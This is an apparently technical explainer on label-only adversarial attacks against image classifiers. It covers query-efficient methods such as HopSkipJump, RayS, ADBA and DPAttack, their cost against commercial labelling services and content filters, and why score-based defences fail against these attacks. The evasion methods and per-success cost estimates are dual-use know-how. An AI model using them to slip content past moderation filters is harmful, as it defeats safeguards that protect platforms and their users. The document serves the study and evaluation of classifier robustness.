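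Suppose the boundary point is (8.33, 0). HopSkipJump's first step is as long as the current distance from the original, which takes the picture to about (14.2, 5.9). The line from there back to the original crosses the boundary at about (5.4, 2.2), so the first round reduces the distance from 8.33 to 5.81. A second round with the same four probes and a shorter step reduces it to 5.37, compared with a smallest possible distance of 5.

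Axis probes give the same estimate, (0.71, 0.71), for any normal with two positive components, including (0.99, 0.14), whose cosine with the estimate is only 0.80. An attacker who kept using these four probes on the example filter would approach a distance of 5.05 but never get below it. Random probe directions avoid this problem because their average gets closer to the true normal as their number grows.

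#### Photographs need many more probes

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the normal, so each label adds very little. If the boundary is flat near $x_t$, the typical cosine between the estimate and the true normal is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \pi n / (2B)}}.$$

With 150,528 pixel values, the cosine is about 0.02 for 100 probes and about 0.2 for 10,000. Even 0.02 is better than a single random direction, whose cosine is typically about 0.003. Chen and colleagues use $100\sqrt{t}$ probes in round $t$, so the first round uses 100 and the 25th uses 500.

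The probes must also be the right size. Binary search never puts $x_t$ exactly on the boundary, so if the probes are smaller than the remaining gap, almost all return the same label and the average is mostly noise. If they are too large, the boundary may curve noticeably within their reach. *PopSkipJump* (2021) summarises Chen and colleagues' settings for the L2 norm. Binary search continues until the interval is $n^{-3/2}$ times the current distance, and the probe size $\delta$ is the current distance divided by $n$. For a photograph with 150,528 values, such a search takes about 26 halvings, which is few compared with the 100 or more probes.

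These tiny probes suit experiments in which the researcher feeds decimal numbers straight into a model. An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels. At an L2 distance of 10, $\delta$ is about 0.00007 spread over the whole picture, so rounding to the nearest level would erase the probe. An attacker who can upload only such files needs much larger probes, which introduce errors because the boundary is curved.

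Because $x_t$ is slightly on the wrong-label side, more than half of the probes may return the wrong label. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average weight from every weight. If 70 of 100 probes return the wrong label, the average weight is 0.4, so the weight of each of those 70 falls from +1 to +0.6 and the weight of each of the other 30 goes from −1 to −1.4. Each probe with the rarer label then counts for more, which makes the estimate less noisy.

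Chen and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the method, with access to the true gradient, converges to a point where the line from the original image meets the boundary at right angles. The nearest boundary point has this property, but so can points further away. They suggest that a targeted attack can get stuck at one of these further points because it starts from an arbitrary picture of the target class.

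The method also depends on consistent answers. One incorrect label during a binary search sends the attacker into the wrong half of the interval and wastes every later query in that search. *PopSkipJump* adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers whose answers vary at random.

### Searching over plus and minus signs

The L-infinity norm measures only the largest change to any pixel, so changing every other pixel by the same amount doesn't increase it. On the two-pixel filter, the point (3, 4) is nearest in L2 distance, but its L-infinity distance is 4. Raising both pixels by 3.57 also reaches the boundary, with a smaller L-infinity distance. In general, if the boundary is flat, the best L-infinity change raises every pixel whose component of the normal is positive and lowers every pixel whose component is negative, all by the same amount. The attacker therefore needs to know only the sign of each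 component.

*RayS* (2020) uses this to restrict the search to directions made up only of +1s and −1s. In the simplest version, the attacker starts with +1 for every pixel and measures the distance to the boundary, called the radius. The attacker then flips one sign at a time and keeps each flip that shrinks the radius. Before measuring a new radius, the attacker makes one query in the new direction at the current best radius. If the original label comes back, the flip hasn't helped, and the attacker drops it without a binary search. Sign-OPT uses the same shortcut.

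One pass through a photograph this way would take 150,528 flips, so the full version of RayS flips large blocks first. It divides the list of pixel values into two halves and tries flipping each, then does the same with quarters, eighths and so on. This works better the more often neighbouring pixels need the same sign.

Take an invented filter with four pixels that allows a picture when

$$0.6\,d_1 + 0.5\,d_2 - 0.4\,d_3 - 0.3\,d_4 \geq 9.$$

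The attacker starts with the direction (+1, +1, +1, +1), along which the weighted sum grows by only 0.4 for each unit of radius, so the radius is 22.5. Flipping the first half gives (−1, −1, +1, +1), which never reaches the boundary. Flipping the second half instead gives (+1, +1, −1, −1), and the radius falls to 5. The attacker has found the best possible direction with two flips. The attacker then tries flipping each of the four pixels individually, and each flip fails the quick check and uses one query.

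#### Comparing two directions without measuring either

RayS still needs a binary search for every flip that passes the quick check. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) try to avoid these searches too in *ADBA*. Their method flips two neighbouring blocks separately to get two candidate directions, then queries both at the current best radius. If neither gets a wrong label, the attacker keeps the old direction. If only one does, the attacker adopts it immediately. If both do, the attacker lowers the radius and queries both again, until only one still gets a wrong label.

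Suppose the current radius is 8 and the boundary lies at distances 3 and 4.5 along the two candidate directions. Both get a wrong label at 8, but only the first does at 4, so the attacker chooses it after four queries. Two binary searches of ten queries each would have taken 20. In a refined version, Wang and colleagues set the trial radius using the median of the statistical distribution of boundary distances instead of the midpoint. They report that telling two directions apart then takes four queries on average.

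Saving queries this way can lead the attacker to replace a better direction with a worse one. In the example, the attacker records a radius of 4 for the winning direction, although its true distance is 3. In the next comparison, a candidate with a true distance of 3.5 could get a wrong label at 4 while the other candidate does not. Under ADBA's rules, the candidate at 3.5 would then replace the better direction. Wang and colleagues accept rough distances because early directions are usually far from the final one, so measuring them exactly is a poor use of queries.

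#### Starting from the picture's own patterns

ADBA and RayS both start with +1 everywhere, which brightens the whole picture evenly. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* introduces DPAttack, which chooses a better start without any queries.

The attacker divides the original picture into small squares, for example 8 by 8 pixels, and applies the discrete cosine transform, which describes each square as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns. The attacker then generates random noise in which each pattern varies from square to square as much as it does in the picture, turns this noise back into pixel values, and keeps only the sign of each value. In natural pictures, coarse patterns usually vary most, so the result tends to have patches of +1 and patches of −1.

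On ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the median L-infinity distance to the boundary was 0.069 along this starting direction and 0.341 along ordinary Gaussian noise, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The paper's proposed explanation is that models are most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in natural pictures. Its measurements only partly support this. In the brightness channel, which had the greatest effect on the models overall, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 for a vision transformer but only 0.03 for ResNet-50, so this correlation doesn't explain the better start on ResNet-50 well.

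The method needs some setup because the size of the squares affects how well it works. Choosing a size automatically for each picture takes about 15 queries on standard models and 25 on models trained to resist attacks.

DPAttack also changes how the attacker picks blocks to flip. Dividing the picture into halves and quarters can split a patch of equal signs, or group pixels that need opposite changes, so that the benefit of flipping some cancels out the harm of flipping others. The attacker instead treats each unbroken run of equal signs in the starting direction as a unit. With squares of 8 by 8 pixels, a photograph of 150,528 values has about 11,000 runs. As in ADBA, the attacker compares two flipped groups at a time, but when only one of them works, the attacker then compares it with a direction saved earlier.

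The fast gradient sign method, a well-known white-box attack, changes every pixel by the same amount according to the sign of the gradient. The DPAttack paper argues that flipping signs by trial and error gradually recovers the same pattern, provided the attacker doesn't choose too many wrong blocks. The attacker usually doesn't need all of it. The paper cites earlier work on a score-based attack, which found that the signs of the top 20 to 30% of gradient values were often enough to fool a model.

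### Recovering a hidden score from labels

An attacker can also use labels to reconstruct the score that a service withholds. Repeating a question is enough for a chat model that picks its words at random. An image classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time, so the attacker has to add a little random noise to each copy of the picture.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a targeted attack. The attacker starts with a picture of the target class, makes noisy copies of it, and counts how many the model still assigns to that class. More copies keep the label when the picture is well inside the target class than when it is close to the boundary. The attacker can therefore use the share that keeps the label as a substitute for the score, because it rises and falls with the *margin*,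 which is how far the picture is from losing its label.

Ilyas and colleagues use the substitute score in an attack they designed for services that reveal only a few scores. They alternate between moving the picture closer to the original, as far as they can without losing the target label, and altering it to raise the substitute score, so that it can move closer again. If the service returns a ranked list of labels without scores, as they say Google Photos does, they also use the target's position in the list, which lets them detect a rise from fifth place to third that the top label alone would not show.

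#### What a difference in score costs

For a linear model, one can calculate exactly how the share depends on the margin. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, and let $m$ be the margin, measured in standard deviations of the change that the noise causes in the score. A noisy copy then keeps its label with probability $\Phi(m)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of 1.0 gives 84.1%, and a margin of 0.9 gives 81.6%.

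An attacker who wants to tell these two pictures apart has to detect a difference of about 2.5 percentage points. With $N$ noisy copies of each picture, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.841 \times 0.159 + 0.816 \times 0.184}{N}} \approx \frac{0.533}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The difference equals two standard errors when $N$, the number of queries at each point, is about 1,800, so the attacker needs about 3,600 queries in total. If the service returned scores with enough decimal places, the attacker would see the difference after two queries.

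The cost depends heavily on how close the picture is to the boundary:

| Margins to tell apart | Share of copies that keep the label | Queries at each point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.0 | 54.0% and 50.0% | About 1,300 |
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 84.1% and 81.6% | About 1,800 |
| 3.0 and 2.9 | 99.87% and 99.81% | About 48,000 |

When a picture is far from the boundary, nearly every noisy copy keeps its label, so the attacker learns almost nothing. More noise would reduce the picture's distance to the boundary, measured in standard deviations of the noise, but it would also shrink the difference between the two pictures on that scale. In a real network, it would also average over parts of the boundary that face different directions.

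Ilyas and colleagues used uniform noise instead of Gaussian noise. For a linear model with many pixels this makes little difference, because the sum of many small independent changes is close to Gaussian. They made only 50 copies for each substitute score, so at a share of 84% the standard error is about 5 percentage points, twice the difference in the example. They could tolerate such rough scores because they estimated each gradient from 50 scores, which averaged out much of the error.

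That comes to about 2,500 labels for one gradient estimate, and the whole attack typically took millions of queries per picture. An attacker could therefore still obtain the hidden scores, but only with many queries. Reconstructing scores is usually a poor use of labels for an attacker who only wants to fool the model. HopSkipJump could use the same 2,500 queries to test 2,500 different directions at the boundary, and every label would contribute to its estimate of the normal.

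## How many queries does it take to fool a commercial service?

In a 2026 test on four commercial image-labelling services, the median successful attack took just over 20 queries. In 2017, the Boundary Attack took more than a million queries on a research model. Attackers became far more efficient, but much of the drop comes from the very different goals of the two experiments.

### Results from before 2025

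On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million model calls to converge. Brendel and colleagues measured a median squared change per pixel value of 0.0000001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The square root is about 0.0003, or less than a tenth of one brightness level in a picture with levels from 0 to 255. An ordinary image file can't store a change that small. The white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, which had full access to the gradient, produced a larger change on the same model.

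Most of the 1.2 million calls therefore went into shrinking a change that people could no longer see. Far fewer calls were enough to make the change barely visible, which is all most attackers would want.

Brendel and colleagues tested Clarifai's brand and celebrity models on selected photographs in which the logo or face was clearly visible and the model named it correctly. They presented five examples for each model. These ten chosen pictures can show that the attack works on a commercial service, but not how often it succeeds. They found the Clarifai models harder to fool than models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Most of the Clarifai pictures needed larger changes, and some had slightly noticeable noise.

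*QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of queries by choosing probes from a much smaller set of directions than a photograph's pixel values allow. It includes case studies on the commercial platforms Megvii's Face++ and Microsoft Azure. Like the Clarifai examples, these case studies show that such an attack is possible, but they don't measure how often it would succeed.

### Four generations of attack on one model

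Running old and new attacks on the same model with the same perturbation budget is a fairer way to measure progress. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, the paper that introduced DPAttack, does this for ResNet-50 with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. The table shows the share of pictures on which each attack succeeded within the query limit. The DPAttack results are for its adaptive version, which chooses the size of its squares separately for each picture.

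| Query limit | HopSkipJump (2019) | RayS (2020) | ADBA (2024) | DPAttack (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

By 2020, an attacker with 1,000 queries could fool this model on nine pictures out of ten. The later methods mainly help attackers who have fewer than a few hundred queries. DPAttack's lead over ADBA is 32.5 percentage points at 50 queries but only 4 at 1,000. With 200 pictures per test, a 4-point difference could be partly due to chance.

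The table probably understates HopSkipJump's performance. Its success rate fell from 23.0% with a limit of 3,000 queries to 21.0% with a limit of 5,000. Counting successes at each limit in a single run couldn't produce this drop, so the figures must come from separate runs or different settings. The DPAttack team did adjust the number of probes per round, because the usual 100 would have used up the smallest limits before the first step. HopSkipJump also moves in any direction, while the other three attacks in the table use only the plus-and-minus patterns that suit an L-infinity budget.

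ResNet-50 is also one of the easier targets. Across the nine undefended ImageNet models in the paper, DPAttack's success rate within 50 queries ranged from 18.5% to 65%. The team also attacked a large CLIP model, which classifies pictures by matching them to text descriptions. DPAttack fooled it on 39.5% of pictures within 50 queries and 78.5% within 1,000, and reached 100% only when the limit was 40,000. At that limit, the median was 103 queries and the average was 1,555, because a minority of pictures used most of the queries.

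### The 2026 test on four services

The DPAttack team then tested their attack on live labelling services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. They drew photographs at random from ImageNet's validation set and ran untargeted attacks. Citing the high cost of the calls, they compared DPAttack only with ADBA, the strongest of the older attacks in their local tests. These are the results for a budget of 0.05:

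| Service | ADBA: success | ADBA: median queries | DPAttack: success | DPAttack: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 61 | 100% | 23 |
| Google | 53% | 26 | 100% | 21 |
| Tencent | 33% | 25 | 75% | 23 |
| Baidu | 65% | 25 | 90% | 21 |

With the budget doubled to 0.1, DPAttack succeeded on 97% to 100% of pictures, with medians of 15 to 17 queries. All the medians cover successful attacks only.

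The attack uses most of its 21 to 23 queries to choose the size of the squares. A version with a fixed size had medians of 6 queries on Imagga, 22 on Google, 10 on Tencent and 9 on Baidu. An attack that succeeds after six queries has barely searched, so its success must come mostly from the starting pattern. However, the fixed version had lower success rates, at 67% to 91%, and its query counts leave out any queries used to find a good size beforehand.

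#### How many pictures, and how many tries?

The paper gives a general figure of 200 pictures for its success rates, but no separate figure for the services. All 24 success rates it lists for the services are whole percentages. With 200 pictures, about half should end in .5, as many of the ResNet-50 rates do. The team may have used 100 pictures per service or rounded the results. With 100 pictures, the 75% success rate on Tencent would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

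The paper also doesn't give the query limit for the services. ADBA's successful attacks on Google took 28 queries on average. On ResNet-50, its average was 32 with a limit of 50 and 56 with a limit of 100. The limit on Google was therefore probably close to 50, as it probably was on Tencent and Baidu, where the averages were similar. On Imagga, ADBA averaged 105 queries, so the limit there must have been higher than 105.

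If the query limits differed between the services, we can't conclude from the success rates in the table that Imagga is easier to fool than Tencent. A low limit also favours DPAttack, whose lead over ADBA on ResNet-50 was much larger at 50 queries than at 1,000. The quarter of pictures that failed to fool Tencent may have needed more queries.

#### What counted as a wrong answer?

The biggest uncertainty is what counted as success. The paper defines it as a change in the top label, which works for a research model that assigns each picture to one of 1,000 classes. But labelling services often return several labels for a picture, and more than one can be correct. The paper doesn't explain how the team handled such lists or matched a service's vocabulary to ImageNet's class names.

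In Clarifai's sample response, "public" scored only slightly higher than "tramway". If an alteration moved "tramway" ahead of "public", the top label would change, but the answer would be no worse. A stricter test would require "tramway" and its synonyms to disappear from the list. Another test could count only labels that are wrong for the picture, but a person or a dictionary would be needed to judge them.

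A loose definition of success might explain why the services look so fragile. DPAttack succeeded on every picture on Google, with an average of 19 queries, but on only 39.5% of pictures within 20 queries on ResNet-50. Google's model could be less robust, but that would be surprising because Brendel and colleagues found Clarifai's models harder to fool than research models. Their criterion was stricter in practice, because a picture of a Pepsi logo has only one right answer, whereas a general labelling service can swap one reasonable description for another.

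The 2026 results show that a few dozen queries can often change a commercial service's first answer, but not how often the new answer would mislead anyone.

### How visible is a change of 0.05?

A budget of 0.05 allows each pixel value to change by about 13 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Attacks like DPAttack and RayS use the full amount almost everywhere. A mid-grey value of 128 becomes 115 or 141, and where a patch of raised values meets a patch of lowered ones, values that were equal end up about 26 levels apart, a tenth of the whole range. Gravel or leaves may hide the pattern, but a clear sky or a plain wall would probably look blotchy. The change is about 160 times as large as the one the Boundary Attack had reached when it converged.

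In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) asked 127 people to rate a mixture of unaltered pictures and pictures altered with this same budget of 0.05. Participants scored each picture from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very much visible). The table shows how often they gave one of the two lowest scores, meaning they saw no alteration or only a slight one.

| Attack | Scores of 0 or 1 |
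|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT, which changes wave patterns | 82% |
| ECLIPSE, which blurs its estimate of the gradient | 63% |
| SimBA, which changes single pixel values | 27% |
| Square Attack, which changes large squares | 9% |

For both SimBA and the Square Attack, more than half of the participants rated the pictures "very much visible". All four attacks had the same budget, so the L-infinity norm alone is a poor guide to what people notice.

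All four are score-based attacks, and the survey didn't include DPAttack. The Square Attack is probably the closest comparison, since both change whole patches by the full budget, although DPAttack's patches are usually smaller and follow patterns taken from the picture. The DPAttack paper has no survey of its own and uses standard measures of image similarity instead. By these measures, DPAttack is level with RayS and ADBA under an L-infinity budget and slightly behind the other attacks.

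The survey may overstate how suspicious people would be in practice. Its participants knew that some pictures might have been altered, and those who had never heard of adversarial examples gave higher scores even to unaltered pictures. A moderator who glances at a picture for two seconds might miss much more, and visibility hardly matters if no person looks at the picture.

#### Compression can undo the attack

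Panebianco and colleagues also tested whether altered pictures still worked after JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploads. For each attack, they used 150 cat pictures, altered with a budget of 0.1 to make a model classify them as dogs. They counted a picture as surviving if compression lowered the model's confidence in "dog" by less than 0.05. By this strict standard, 19% of ECLIPSE's pictures survived, 15% of the Square Attack's, 2% of SimBA's and 1% of SimBA-DCT's.

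SimBA-DCT was the hardest attack to see and the easiest to destroy. Panebianco and colleagues suggest that ECLIPSE and the Square Attack did better because their changes are coarser. DPAttack's patches are also fairly coarse, so they may survive better than changes to single pixels, but this is a guess.

An attacker who queries a service directly can avoid part of the problem by sending JPEG files from the start, because the labels then reflect the compression. The attack can still fail if a website compresses the finished picture again before passing it on.

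#### Less visible changes cost more queries

On ResNet-50 with an L2 budget of 5, the adaptive version of DPAttack succeeded on 18% of pictures within 100 queries, 44.5% within 1,000 and 63.5% within 5,000. At an L-infinity budget of 0.05, it had reached 66% within 100 queries. The L2 budget is smaller, because shifting all 150,528 values of a photograph by 0.05 gives an L2 distance of about 19.

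In this comparison, an attacker needs about 50 times as many queries to reach a similar success rate with a much fainter change. An attack's query count is therefore hard to interpret without its perturbation budget.

### Choosing the wrong answer in advance

All the service results above come from untargeted attacks. Comparing DPAttack with *GuidedRay*, published in September 2026, gives a sense of how much harder a targeted attack is. Both papers include tests on DenseNet-121, another common ImageNet model, although the teams took their trained copies from different collections.

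| | DPAttack, untargeted | GuidedRay, targeted |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity budget | 0.05 (13 levels) | 0.2 (51 levels) |
| Success within 500 queries | 92.0% | 17.1% |
| Success within 1,000 queries | 98.5% | 24.6% |
| Success within 5,000 queries | Not reported | 40.2% |

The targeted attacker had four times the budget but succeeded much less often. A change of up to 51 levels is as much as a fifth of the brightness range, and a person would easily notice it if it covered most of the picture.

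GuidedRay was the best of the six attacks compared in its own paper. It needed 641 queries to reach a success rate of 20%, while HopSkipJump needed 1,557. HopSkipJump's success rate reached 35.5% within 5,000 queries, and RayS, which doesn't use a picture from the target class, never succeeded.

A targeted attacker can struggle even to find a first adversarial image to refine. GuidedRay took 5,000 ImageNet pictures, gave each a random target class, and moved each picture along a direction made of plus and minus signs, checking 200 distances for the target label. The label appeared in 0.5% of cases when the direction came from an unrelated picture, and in only 10.1% when it came from a picture of the target class. An untargeted attacker rarely has this problem, because any of the 999 wrong classes will do.

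GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet within 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% with one picture of the target class to 77.4% with 30. For everyday objects, an attacker could collect 30 pictures in a few minutes, although the model must already assign each one to the target class.

The number of classes also seems to matter. GuidedRay attacked tiny pictures from two collections, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred, using a budget of 0.03 for both. Within 5,000 queries, it succeeded on 81.0% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 30.4% of the CIFAR-100 pictures.

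We can't estimate from either set of results how many queries it would take to get past a content filter; that would require experiments on filters. If a filter has only two answers, the attacker has only one wrong answer to aim for, which makes the task harder than changing "tabby cat" to any of 999 other labels. But "allowed" covers an enormous range of pictures, so it should be easier to reach than one particular class out of 1,000.

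### What the queries cost in money

The table estimates the cost of several of the query counts above at $0.0032 per request, the price Zhang and colleagues reported for Clarifai in 2026. The estimates are rough because prices differ between services and none of these attacks ran on Clarifai at that price.

| Attack | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DPAttack on Google, budget 0.05, median success | 21 | $0.07 |
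| DPAttack on ResNet-50, budget 0.05, average success within 1,000 queries | 131 | $0.42 |
| GuidedRay on DenseNet-121, targeted, budget 0.2, average success within 5,000 queries | 1,169 | $3.74 |
| Boundary Attack on ResNet-50, run until it converged | 1.2 million | $3,840 |

The last row also differs from the others in how long the queries take. At one query per second, 21 queries take less than half a minute, and 1.2 million take about two weeks.

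These amounts leave out the money that an attacker spends on failures. Suppose the attacker tries one picture after another and gives up on each at a limit of $L$ queries. If a share $s$ of the attempts succeed, and the successful ones take $\bar{q}$ queries on average, the number of queries per success is

$$\frac{s\,\bar{q} + (1-s)\,L}{s}.$$

For GuidedRay, $s$ is 0.402, $\bar{q}$ is 1,169 and $L$ is 5,000. That gives about 8,600 queries, or $27.50, per success, which is more than seven times the figure in the table. Failures add much less for DPAttack on ResNet-50. With a limit of 1,000 queries, each success takes about 157 queries, or 50 cents.

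DPAttack is even cheaper if the attacker gives up early. With a limit of 50 queries, only 55% of attempts succeed, but the successful ones take 23 queries on average. Including the failed attempts, each success takes about 64 queries and costs 20 cents. This suits a spammer who has hundreds of pictures and doesn't mind which of them get through. Someone who needs one particular picture to work can't give up early, and may have to pay for thousands of queries.

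## Why do defences built for scores fail against attacks that ignore them?

Several published defences make these searches much harder for attackers who read scores, but many of them do nothing against attackers who read only labels. This seems paradoxical, because a label contains less information than a set of scores, and an attacker with less information should be easier to stop.

In principle, a defence that stopped every possible attacker with scores would also stop every attacker who sees only labels. The label is the class with the highest score, so an attacker who receives scores can work out the label, ignore the scores and run HopSkipJump or any other attack that needs only labels.

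"Harder to defend against" must then describe the attack method, not the attacker's access. Most defences interfere with one signal, such as the gradient or the scores, and have no effect on an attack that never uses that signal. A decision-based attack uses very few signals, so few of these defences affect it.

A defence should be tested against both score-based and decision-based attacks. If $s$ is the best score-based success rate after the defence and $d$ is the best decision-based one, attackers who receive the scores can reach at least $\max(s, d)$, because they can use either kind of attack. Testing with score-based attacks alone would measure only $s$, and a defence that preserves labels cannot lower $d$.

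### Withholding and rounding

Rounding is the simplest example of this limit. Like SafeSearch's coarse levels, rounded scores hide small changes, so a score-based attacker has to make larger alterations before the returned score differs.

If a provider rounds scores more and more coarsely, the attacker eventually sees only "blocked" or "allowed", which is all a decision-based attack needs. Rounding or withholding scores can make a score-based attack as difficult as a decision-based one, but no more difficult, and it also takes the scores away from honest customers.

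### Scores that point the wrong way

A more inventive defence still returns detailed scores but makes them misleading. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022; not the Chen behind HopSkipJump) proposes one called AAA. It works on the margin $\ell$, the gap between the model's highest logit and the next highest. A score-based attacker tries to reduce this margin to zero, where the label changes, and usually keeps an alteration only if it shrinks the margin.

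AAA divides the possible margins into intervals of width $\tau$ and reverses the order inside each one. If $a$ is the midpoint of the interval that contains the true margin, the linear version of AAA displays

$$\ell' = a - \alpha(\ell - a), \qquad a = \tau\left(\left\lfloor \frac{\ell}{\tau} \right\rfloor + \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 6 and $\alpha$ to 1, which gives these values:

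| True margin | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed margin | 7 | 9 | 11 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

When an alteration reduces the true margin from 9 to 7, the displayed margin rises from 9 to 11, so the attacker discards it. A change that moves the picture away from the boundary, raising the true margin from 9 to 11, looks like progress. The displayed margin does fall sharply when the true margin drops below 6, but an attacker taking small steps rarely gets that far, because they keep rejecting the steps that lead there.

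True margins between 0 and 6 still map to values between 0 and 6, so the top class stays the same. AAA then adjusts the logits to keep the displayed confidence close to a corrected version of the model's own confidence. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.52% to 2.46%.

The defence worked well against score-based attacks. Chen and colleagues ran the Square Attack on that network with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and measured how many pictures it still classified correctly.

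| Defence | No attack | After 100 queries | After 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 39.4% | 0.1% |
| Random noise | 91.1% | 60.8% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training (training on altered pictures) | 87.0% | 78.3% | 67.4% |
| AAA | 94.8% | 81.4% | 80.6% |

In tests, an attacker who knew about the defence and deliberately searched in the opposite direction cut accuracy under the linear version to 57.3% after 100 queries. A smoother version, which replaces the sudden jumps with a sine wave, kept accuracy at 76.4%.

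All of these informed attackers still use the scores. An attacker who suspects the scores are false has the simpler option of ignoring them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AAA doesn't stop decision-based attacks, because it barely moves the decision boundary. They considered this acceptable because decision-based attacks needed thousands of queries, while score-based ones needed dozens.

#### What happens if the attacker switches?

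To support that position, they ran RamBoAttack, the decision-based attack by Vo and colleagues, on the undefended network. They didn't run it against AAA, but AAA leaves almost every label unchanged, so the result should be nearly the same. The last column below gives the lower of the two accuracies for each L2 budget, which is the most the defended model could retain if the attacker chose the better method.

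| L2 budget | AAA, under the Square Attack | No defence, under RamBoAttack | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.6% | 94.8% | 92.6% |
| 1.0 | 90.0% | 94.7% | 90.0% |
| 1.5 | 82.4% | 94.1% | 82.4% |
| 2.0 | 73.0% | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| 2.5 | 63.5% | 10.4% | 10.4% |

AAA looks like a real improvement when the budget is small, because RamBoAttack achieved almost nothing in 2,500 queries. At a budget of 2.5, an attacker who ignores the scores would reduce accuracy to about 10%, so the reported 63.5% would be badly misleading.

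Even the small-budget rows may overstate AAA's accuracy, because RamBoAttack may not represent decision-based attacks well at this query limit. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) ran HopSkipJump on a different CIFAR-10 network with an L2 budget of 1.0, and it succeeded on 86.4% of pictures within 2,000 queries. The results aren't directly comparable, because the networks differ and Chen and colleagues rounded every picture to 256 brightness levels before classifying it, which can erase the tiny probes that some decision-based attacks use. Still, the gap is so large that the 90.0% in the table shouldn't be taken as AAA's accuracy against the best decision-based attack.

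The argument that these attacks need too many queries has also weakened since 2022. DPAttack needed a median of just over 20 queries on live services, although its perturbation budget of 0.05 was about three times the one Chen and colleagues used on ImageNet.

"Adversarial Attack on Attackers" (AAA) suggests autonomous driving as an application for its defence. But an attacker who sees only the speed limit on a car's dashboard never receives the scores that AAA distorts, so the defence would protect the car only against attackers who can read scores from the camera unit.

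*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) continues this line of work. It is aimed at score-based attackers who adapt to the defence, and its formal threat model again defines the attacker as someone who uses the returned scores to reduce the margin. This definition excludes attackers who read only labels.

### Hidden gradients

Gradient masking fails for a similar reason, as Brendel and colleagues showed with *defensive distillation*. This defence trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's probabilities. During training, both networks divide their logits by a temperature $T$ before converting them into probabilities. After training, the second network uses $T = 1$.

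Removing the temperature makes the network extremely confident. Suppose there are two classes, $T$ was 20 in training, and the second network learned to give the right class a probability of 0.95. Its logits then differ by $20 \times \ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 59$. At $T = 1$, the wrong class gets a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-26}$, and a computer working at ordinary precision rounds the right class's probability to exactly 1. The gradient of the usual training loss, which many white-box attacks follow, becomes zero.

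The label depends only on which logit is larger, and dividing both by 20 doesn't change that. The boundary is in the same place at either temperature, so the choice of temperature doesn't affect an attacker who searches for the boundary using only labels.

Defensive distillation initially cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner restored the rate to almost 100% by computing the gradient from the logits instead. Brendel and colleagues bypassed the defence without gradients or logits. They attacked standard and distilled networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for CIFAR-10, and measured the median squared change per pixel value.

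| | MNIST, standard | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.042 | Failed | 0.000025 | Failed |
| Boundary Attack | 0.0036 | 0.0042 | 0.0000056 | 0.000013 |

Measured by distance rather than squared distance, the Boundary Attack needed changes about 8% larger on MNIST and 52% larger on CIFAR-10 against distilled models. The CIFAR-10 increase isn't trivial, but the typical change is still less than one brightness level out of 256. Brendel and colleagues conclude that distillation adds no significant robustness.

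The experiment includes no score-based attack, so it supports only half of the paper's claim that decision-based attacks withstand simple defences better than "gradient- or score-based attacks". Distillation may well hinder an attacker who reads probabilities, because small differences are lost when a service reports 1.000 for every picture. An attacker who could read the logits would not have this problem.

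A provider can also process pictures before passing them to the model, for instance by compressing or blurring them. If the processing is the same every time, it is part of the system the attacker queries, so every label already reflects it. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) list gradient masking and preprocessing among the defences against which decision-based attacks have proved highly effective. They add that attackers can find out with some of their queries which kind of preprocessing a system uses, and then work around it.

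### Random answers mislead label readers too

Brendel and colleagues suggested in 2018 that decision-based attacks might cope with randomness better than score-based ones, but they did not test this. Their argument is weakened by the fact that random changes can flip labels near the boundary, where decision-based attackers send most of their queries.

Byun and colleagues tested the same defence against both kinds of attack. They added fresh Gaussian noise to every picture before it reached the model, with a standard deviation of 0.001 or 0.01 for pixel values between 0 and 1. The larger amount is about two and a half brightness levels. The table shows how many of 250 ImageNet pictures each attack altered successfully within 20,000 queries and an L2 budget of 5.

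| Attack | What it reads | No defence | Noise of 0.001 | Noise of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | Labels | 88.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 99.6% | 32.4% | 8.4% |
| GeoDA | Labels | 72.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% |
| SimBA | Scores | 74.4% | 50.4% | 10.0% |
| SimBA-DCT | Scores | 95.2% | 68.4% | 10.4% |
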